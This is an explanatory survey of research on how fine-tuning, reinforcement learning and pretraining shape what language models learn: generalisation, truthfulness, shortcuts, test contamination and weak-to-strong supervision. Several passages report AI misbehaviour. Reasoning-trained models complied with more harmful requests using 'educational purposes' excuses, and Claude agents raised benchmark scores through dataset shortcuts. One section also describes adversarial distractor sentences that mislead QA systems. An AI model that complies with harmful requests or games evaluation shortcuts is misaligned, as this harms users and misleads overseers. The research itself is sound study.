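If supervised fine-tuning rewards one exact wording, it might teach a model to repeat its training answers without learning the rule behind them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this with two tasks. In one, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, using compass points in training and words like "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

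The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task to get a common starting point. They then continued training with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation for each. The table shows success under the changed rules. For navigation, success means the share of correct steps.

| Task | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
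|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Worse navigation alone can't explain the fall to 1.3%, because guessing among a handful of directions would score higher. More likely, the fine-tuned model kept giving compass points when the prompt asked for something else. That would be a serious failure to follow new instructions, but the model may still have had the spatial skill.

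Two details complicate the claim in the paper's title. Without the initial fine-tuning, every reinforcement-learning run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses and the checker could not extract answers from them. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. It improved accuracy under the changed card rules by 6.0 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round. A good part of the benefit therefore depended on practice at correcting mistakes.

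Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that fine-tuning can generalise too. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions from a larger Qwen model, including its long exploratory reasoning. They kept only solutions with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little, or had got worse, at other things, so an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't generalise. With more training, its scores on coding, science and following instructions typically dipped and then rose above the base model's.

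The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows scores after eight passes through different datasets of similar size.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Short solutions by people, of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
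| Solutions by a model, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same solutions with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| A number game, with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where training on worked examples of a game called Countdown nearly tripled the model's score in competition mathematics. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. The game teaches hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, but the examples demonstrate how to try an approach, check it and back out. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the mathematics data gained little or got worse, and its responses stayed long, so a model apparently must already have some ability before it can learn more than style from such examples.

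Repetition also helped. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. But in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, many passes over unfamiliar facts damaged the model's existing knowledge. The difference may be that a habit such as checking one's work is useful for many more questions than a single fact is.

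Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same model and questions, with the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, though they caution that the total computation differed and that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of learning from a strong model's solutions. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, worked about as well as those from Qwen. Fine-tuning can evidently pass on a general way of working once some model has it, but these experiments don't show that fine-tuning on short human solutions could have produced one.

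However, models trained on the long reasoning complied with more harmful requests than models trained on the same solutions without it. Justifications such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67% of their responses, compared with 31% for models trained without the reasoning and 6% for the base model.

So the contrast in Chu and colleagues' title is too general. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of this literature, likewise suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from the method itself.

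### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it already has. They usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 40%, but its pass@100 has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

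Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's successful attempts at 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

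Supervised fine-tuning behaved differently in their tests, where a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the gradient derivation, because cross-entropy can teach a solution that the model would never have sampled.

Later experiments partly confirm the pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, though that drop would amount to only one problem on a test of 30.

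Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which tokens account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

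These results suggest that the base model already had most of the necessary skill and needed better choices at only a few positions. But using the base model's own top choice at those positions gave an accuracy of only 14.7%. Sampling whole responses with a strong bias towards those most probable under the base model also brought no consistent gain on these problems. Reinforcement learning had selected choices because they led to right answers, and the base model's probabilities alone don't identify those choices.

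The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities comes from tasks that combine familiar steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions $f$ and $g$ but never saw $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught them to combine the functions, and they could transfer this skill to new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, similarly found that after reinforcement learning on the Countdown game, models could handle more numbers than in training and solutions with an unfamiliar structure. The models first learned balanced structures, which split the work evenly between two parts, and remained weak on some lopsided ones.

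*Composition-RL* (2026) reports large gains on ordinary mathematics problems joined into chains. Training on chains of two raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. These are averages over eight attempts, so the models might already have been able to solve the same chains before training, given many more tries.

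Results are weaker when a problem requires a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

Qu argues that the answer depends on the base model. Reinforcement learning makes complete solutions common if the model already finds them occasionally. If the model can do each step but never puts the steps together, training may or may not succeed. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. Supervised training on a modest number of complete solutions was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

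One of Yue and colleagues' experiments used 2,000 training problems with eight attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts per pass. A model that solves such problems once in 100,000 attempts would produce an average of about 0.16 correct solutions per pass, so almost every update would contain no useful reward. With one success in 100 attempts, the average would be 160.

Qu's account explains most of the conflicting results and also suggests how training could go beyond the base model in stages. Once a model reliably solves chains of two problems, it will sometimes solve a chain of three, and training can reinforce those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, extends a model's capacity beyond the base model. The training that comes before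 reinforcement learning also matters. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models improved results at large numbers of attempts as well as small ones, while fine-tuning first and then applying reinforcement learning mostly made the output less varied.

Yue and colleagues tested openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters with the training methods of early 2025, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. Their measure also sets a low bar for the base model, since it counts a correct solution that appears only once in 1,000 attempts. Such a solution is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so making it appear every time improves what the model can do, even if the solution isn't new.

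### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers usually needs an answer key, but the next token of a text can serve as one. Suppose a web page has the sentence "The train covers 120 km in two hours, so its average speed is 60 km/h." The software shows the model everything before "60", lets it write out some reasoning, and rewards it if its prediction matches the page. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed this kind of training, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* and *PretrainZero*, both from 2025, develop related ideas. In some of this work, the model predicts a longer segment instead of one token.

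The method takes its targets from found text, as next-token prediction does, but the model generates its own reasoning, as in reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that if the model skips the reasoning and predicts the token directly, the procedure becomes analogous to ordinary pretraining. It still differs if the reward is simply 1 for a match, because without the division by probability, the reward works like exam-style marking and does not train the model to keep its probabilities in line with the text.

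This kind of training uses far more computation per target than ordinary pretraining, which gets a target at every position from a single pass over a text. If the model makes four attempts with 200 tokens of reasoning each, it generates 800 tokens for one target. The extra computation makes more sense for "60" than for a word like "of", which the model can predict without reasoning.

It also doesn't make the targets more reliable, since a model that reaches the correct answer, Canberra, by reasoning gets no reward if the page has Sydney.

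## Typical errors of imitation and of answer keys

A model trained to predict web text should do badly on questions that web writers often get wrong, while one trained on an answer key should do badly where the key has mistakes or where a shortcut gives the same answers as understanding. Researchers have looked for both kinds of error in trained models.

### Questions with a popular wrong answer

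For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. One is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers call the second answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it.

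Each answer was judged for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it contains no false claims, so "I have no comment" always counts as truthful. An answer is informative if it contains information relevant to the question.

| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-3, largest, usual prompt | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| GPT-3, largest, prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58% | 63% | 21% |
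| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58% | 49% | 8% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion parameters | 54% | 65% | 19% |

The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the person, who answered a sample of 250 with internet access and about two minutes per question. Larger models were generally less truthful. With the usual prompt, a list of trivia questions and answers, the smallest GPT-3 scored 37% and the largest 20%. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of similar models with public parameters, the score fell from 44% at 125 million parameters to 27% at 6 billion. The theory of the loss predicts this decline for questions with a popular wrong answer.

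UnifiedQA, which was trained on question-answering datasets, was much more truthful than GPT-3 under similarly neutral conditions, but mostly because it gave fewer informative answers. When the larger UnifiedQA did give an informative answer, it was true about 30% of the time. GPT-3's informative answers were true 19% of the time with the usual prompt and 34% with the prompt encouraging truthfulness, so a few lines of instruction improved this rate at least as much as training on eight datasets. The comparison is loose because UnifiedQA also had a different architecture and different pretraining.

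### Tempting questions or just hard ones

The low scores might be due to odd wording rather than any misconception. The researchers tested an early batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. Some of these might have remained because their wording confused the model.

To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The mirror question, for instance, might become one about smashing a bottle. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models did well on the edited questions, and truthfulness rose with size in every model family. This suggests that the form of the original questions wasn't the problem, since the edited ones had nearly the same form. Rewording the original questions while keeping their meaning also made little difference to the scores.

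The other 380 questions never went through the filter. On these, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.26 between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 0.28 at 175 billion. The decline therefore occurs without the filter, though the filter seems to exaggerate it at 175 billion parameters, the size the researchers filtered against.

The trend with size did not last. By early 2022, models trained on human preferences, given a built-in prompt to be honest, or able to search the web were doing better, and the largest of them beat their smaller versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice version of the test until post-training raised its score to about 60%.

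Higher scores have also become harder to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules about the answer options could pick the right one 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. Evans and others responded with a new version that offers only two options. The questions and answers have also been on the web since 2021, so a recent model may have been trained on them. And the scoring gives models credit for not answering, as the UnifiedQA results show. These problems don't overturn the finding about the 2021 models, which couldn't have been trained on the answers and mostly wrote their own.

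### Checkpoints that switch between plausible and true

TruthfulQA compares finished models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead followed individual models through pretraining, using the released checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OLMo 3 and the Swiss model family Apertus.

In one test, the prompt lists statements that are obviously true or obviously false, each with the right label. For example, it labels "The Renaissance began in Japan" false. The model then has to label either a true statement that sounds wrong (a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) or a common misconception (frogs are reptiles). The examples in the prompt fit both the rule of saying "true" when a statement is true and the rule of saying "true" when it sounds true. These rules give opposite answers on the test statements.

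Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during pretraining rather than improving steadily, so a later checkpoint could be worse than an earlier one at distinguishing true statements from merely plausible ones.

The sharpest swing came in a separate arithmetic test. The prompt has 32 simple arithmetic problems with correct answers, arranged so that the answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the next problem is, for example, 68 − 62, a model that works it out answers 6, while one that continues the pattern answers 33. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's pretraining.

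A test about famous people gave similar results. The prompt contained 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler, such as his dog's name, without saying whom they described. From two trillion training tokens onward, the model named him about 90% of the time. But on questions that needed a further step, such as who his doctor was, accuracy varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

Wen, Wu and colleagues checked a series of less interesting explanations:

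| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on any test jump around | Ten ordinary datasets, same checkpoints | Accuracy was stable |
| Accuracy makes a smooth change look sudden | Measure the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead | The swings remained |
| The model sometimes ignores the answer format | Compare only the probabilities of the set answers | The swings remained |
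| The choice of examples in the prompt was unlucky | Average over four random choices | The swings remained |
| The models had too little training | Use models with 9 to 90 times the data usually recommended for their size | The swings remained |
| The mix of training data changed | Use only the main stage, where the data are randomly shuffled | The swings remained |
| Single training steps knock the model off course | Train a checkpoint for one more step, at several learning rates | Almost no change |
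| Checkpoints scatter around a good average | Average the parameters of five checkpoints | Smaller swings |

The checks on noise and measurement are convincing. The single-step check is weaker because it only shows that the behaviour doesn't switch back and forth from one step to the next. There are many training steps between two checkpoints, and the model could still drift away and back during them.

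The researchers conjecture that general methods compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow patterns learned early in training, and that the most recent data determines which prevail. One small experiment supports this. They continued training a checkpoint on data from stretches of the original run that had favoured either pattern-matching or real arithmetic. Each selection kept the model's behaviour steady in the expected direction, while with randomly chosen data it kept fluctuating.

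Models also don't have one general tendency to favor the truth, since checkpoints that did well on one dataset often did badly on another of the same kind. Even on two collections of film reviews, checkpoints' scores had a correlation of only 0.43 in a test where the model had to learn reversed labels. Differences between checkpoints can still matter after further training. Researchers picked two checkpoints, one with strong results on these tests and one with weak results, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. The stronger then scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions and the weaker 29.8%, although the weaker had trained for longer.

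The pretraining loss looked smooth throughout, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell which of the two rules a checkpoint is following.

### Shortcuts in a correct answer key

Training on answer keys has the same problem, because a model that gets the right answers through a shortcut has as low a loss as one that understands the text. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen systems trained on SQuAD for such shortcuts. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

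A leading system was given a paragraph about how John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, it correctly picked Elway. When researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

A program made these sentences by replacing names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones and adding a false answer of the right type. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. For each question, the researchers used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the system's score most. The average F1 score of the sixteen systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

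People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because only the worst of several attempts counted, which made ordinary slips more likely to lower the score. When one sentence was chosen at random instead, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29. Four of the systems were also tested with nonsensical ten-word strings, chosen by trial and error to mislead them, and their average score fell to 6.7%.

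The systems had apparently learned to find a phrase of the right type near words that also appear in the question. When the four main systems answered incorrectly after a grammatical distractor sentence was added, they took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. The distractors misled them less often when the question shared a run of words with the original paragraph. This kind of matching finds the right phrase in most SQuAD paragraphs, so training on the answer key did not discourage it.

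Adding distractors to the training data raised one system's score on paragraphs containing them from 34.8% to 70.4%, but most of the gain disappeared when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. On those paragraphs, the retrained system scored 39.2% and the original scored 34.3%. The retrained system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar wrong answers.

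These systems predate large-scale pretraining and learned the task mostly from SQuAD, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. Models trained without an answer key can also rely on shortcuts, as GPT-2 did. But a shortcut is more likely to go unnoticed when a model is trained on an answer key for a narrow task, because the test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions and the same shortcut works on both.

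### Test answers already in the training data

A test set drawn from the same source as the training set can also repeat training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular collections of factual questions. Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set, and about 30% had a near-duplicate in the training set with the same answer. For example, one test question asks who played Pink in "Pink Floyd The Wall", and a training question asks who played Pink in the movie "The Wall".

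The researchers then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. The table gives results for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| BART, fine-tuned on the questions | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
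| T5 with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the questions | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |

BART, a pretrained model from Facebook, did no better overall than a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. It almost never got a question right if the answer wasn't in the training set. Its total score alone would suggest that it could answer a quarter of the questions people ask a search engine.

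The larger T5 did better on new answers, and part of that must come from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data did not contain those answers. Questions with new answers tend to concern more obscure facts, because common answers like countries and famous people are likely to be in the training set. Some of the drop from left to right is therefore due to harder questions, not just to the lack of fine-tuning on their answers. Even so, BART's 0.8% is far below what a search-based system achieved on the same questions.

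### Whether a strong model copies wrong labels

SQuAD's shortcuts and the repeated questions would cause problems even if every reference answer were correct, so they are a separate issue from how much a model copies wrong answers in practice.

Relabelling an old dataset is one way to measure how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a savings bank. The accuracy of supervised systems had stayed between 79 and 83% for a decade. The researchers used a recent language model to relabel the standard training data and retrained three of these systems without changing anything else. Their accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled, so the old labels had been limiting it.

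Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the same problem with models much more capable than whoever labels their data. They did this at OpenAI to learn how people might supervise models that know more than they do. They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with errors. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

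$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In one image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the correctly trained model, for a score of about 0.42.

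Students from the GPT-4 family nearly always beat their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors produced almost no gain. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they shared some mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's real accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though a larger model should be better able to fit any set of labels.

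Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. More next-token training also helped. On the chatbot task, recovery improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people preferred.

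### Which errors a model copies

The type of error mattered as much as the number. In a simplified experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor only some of the student's input features, so that the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. The student was hardly better than the supervisor. When they replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so they largely cancel out, as chess players' scattered blunders do.

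Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this for students that can only learn linear functions of fixed features. Let $f$ be the truth and $f+e$ the supervisor's labels. Split each of $f$ and $e$ into a part that the student can represent, marked $\parallel$, and a part that it can't, marked $\perp$. In the simplest case, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor}=\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|e_\perp\|^2,\qquad \text{student}=\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|f_\perp\|^2$$

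The student inherits every error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It is more accurate than its supervisor when the errors it filters out are larger than the part of the truth it can't represent. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, and the student's is 3 if it can't represent the supervisor's main error and 6 if it can. Large language models are not linear, so the formula is only a guide to why equally accurate labels can have different effects.

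A student can also gain if it already knows things its teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time might reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace that knowledge to pretraining. They ran the experiment on hundreds of checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo models. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly suddenly as pretraining went on. In their mathematical model, the gains then level off at a point set by the supervisor's consistent errors.

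Pretraining may also make human errors easier to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had never trained on text by small language models and so had little practice predicting those models' mistakes. A model pretrained on human writing has had a great deal of practice predicting human mistakes. If a labeller thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model has already learned to predict that error. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily a model would learn to answer as its human labellers would.

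### Better results on the same test

Later work has recovered much more of the gap, at least on some datasets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered at best 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, found a method that recovered 97%.

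Another of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong. It compares the supervisor's confidence with the student's own answers to several wordings of the question, then replaces each label with a weighted combination of the two. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, accuracy improved by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't elicited the model's own answers well enough.

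The Claude agents also found shortcuts in the datasets, although the researchers had tried hard to remove them. In the mathematics data, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In the coding data, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were usually right. Both shortcuts raise the score without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge of the subject.

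*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on a model's internal activations to predict which labels are correct, so that the student can learn from only those labels. According to the paper, confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the student encounters examples unlike its training data.

### Separating what people say from what is true

All these methods try to repair the labels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes changing what the model learns from text. It describes a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without imitating people or trying to please them. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories according to their probability. If a web page names Sydney as Australia's capital, the system treats the page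 as evidence that somebody wrote this claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable that the system has to infer.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that six of ten pages say Sydney and four say Canberra. Suppose also that when a country's capital is not its largest city, 60% of writers wrongly name the largest city, and that when the two are the same, only 5% name some other place. If both cities are equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of Canberra are

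$$\frac{0.6^6\times 0.4^4}{0.95^6\times 0.05^4}\approx 260$$

to one. Most of the pages are wrong, but they still point to the right answer, because hardly anyone would mention Canberra if Sydney were the capital. An ordinary next-token predictor could have the same information and would still put 60% on Sydney when asked to continue such a page.

The weak point is the assumption about how often writers are wrong. If people named the wrong city 40% of the time even when the capital was the largest city, the ten pages would fit both theories equally well. Li and Cai prove a general version of this for labels from several supervisors. Adding any amount $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. Comparing sources can therefore reveal where they disagree, but not an error they all share. Popular misconceptions are often errors of this kind.

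Some answers of known reliability can help settle the matter, and Li and Cai's results are fairly encouraging about how many a developer would need. In their linear setting, the number depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. But those answers have to be right, and if people supply them, the variable that developers call "true" could come to mean "what a careful person would accept". This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator.

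Another objection is that using the method on the whole web would take far more work than predicting the next word. For every disputed statement, a system would need to consider many possible theories, along with the writer's knowledge and motives. Any shortcut could bring back the errors the method was meant to avoid. The system can check some claims against calculations or measurements, but it may have only people's statements to go on when judging why a politician resigned.

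## What question-answering training adds to a base model

A base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining, so comparing them shows what the later stages changed. The most visible change is that the post-trained model answers questions. A base model instead continues whatever document the prompt seems to come from, and in many documents a question is not followed by its answer.

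### One request, three prompts

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows two responses to the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," one from GPT-3 and one from InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3. GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth. GPT-3's output doesn't explain the moon landing, but it is a plausible continuation of the text, since the request could easily have come from a list of exercises.

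Worked examples in the prompt can close much of this gap without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method from Askell and colleagues (2021), who put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. If the moon-landing request followed these conversations, the most probable continuation would be an explanation, because every earlier request got a helpful reply.

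The habit of answering depends heavily on the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model closed a quotation mark and wrote the end of a Jupyter notebook (a file format for Python code), including the Python version number, instead of a poem. The request apparently resembled a string inside such a file. In the researchers' experience, post-trained models usually behave much like base models outside a dialogue.

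### Knowledge that a base model fails to use

Separating a model's knowledge from its habit of answering requires a measure of knowledge that doesn't penalise rambling. *Using What You Know*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, systematically compared base models with models that also had supervised training. It found that self-supervised learning alone gives models the basic knowledge needed to answer the study's questions, but that base models fail to use this knowledge appropriately. In the models with supervised training, the internal representations of meaning were aligned with the prompt in a way that made coherent responses possible.

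*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) offers an explanation of how predicting documents teaches a model things it can use to answer questions. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the last word is also the answer to a question, and the words before it work rather like the question. The paper found that lowering the loss on such words in documents also lowers it when a question comes before the same word. It therefore calls learning from documents an implicitly supervised problem. For facts that don't carry over to question answering, it proposes presenting the same document in several formats, which fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with reworded biographies.

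On this account, the base model has already learned to produce "Canberra" in many contexts, and question-answering training only has to teach it to do the same when asked directly for the capital of Australia.

### Whether fine-tuning only selects a style

*LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. When people compared its responses with GPT-4's, they judged the LLaMA model's to be as good or better 43% of the time.

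A thousand examples can't contain much knowledge, so most of what the model used in its responses must have come from pretraining. But people who compare responses also reward tone and layout, and they still preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can produce a plausible assistant, but it leaves open whether a larger amount would add anything else.

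Marks and colleagues review later evidence on both sides of whether post-training can teach a model new abilities. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training depends on what the model has already learned. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

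These results are compatible. Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned strong chess from random starting parameters, so training on enough chess positions can teach a network the game from scratch. The style claim is more plausible as a description of short fine-tuning on familiar kinds of text than as a limit on what fine-tuning can do.

The word "style" can also be too broad. For example, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on long worked solutions, which taught it to check its own work. This habit accounts for most of the difference between a model that solves competition problems and one that doesn't, even though it could also be called a style of writing.

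Researchers can break a model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that under 1% of the features in their setting were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusals, false information or the tokens that mark turns in a dialogue. Their number is a poor guide to their importance, because a single feature for refusing can change a model's response to thousands of questions.

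### Confidence before and after post-training

Post-training can also weaken a model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and checked how often the options in each group were right. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the post-trained one.

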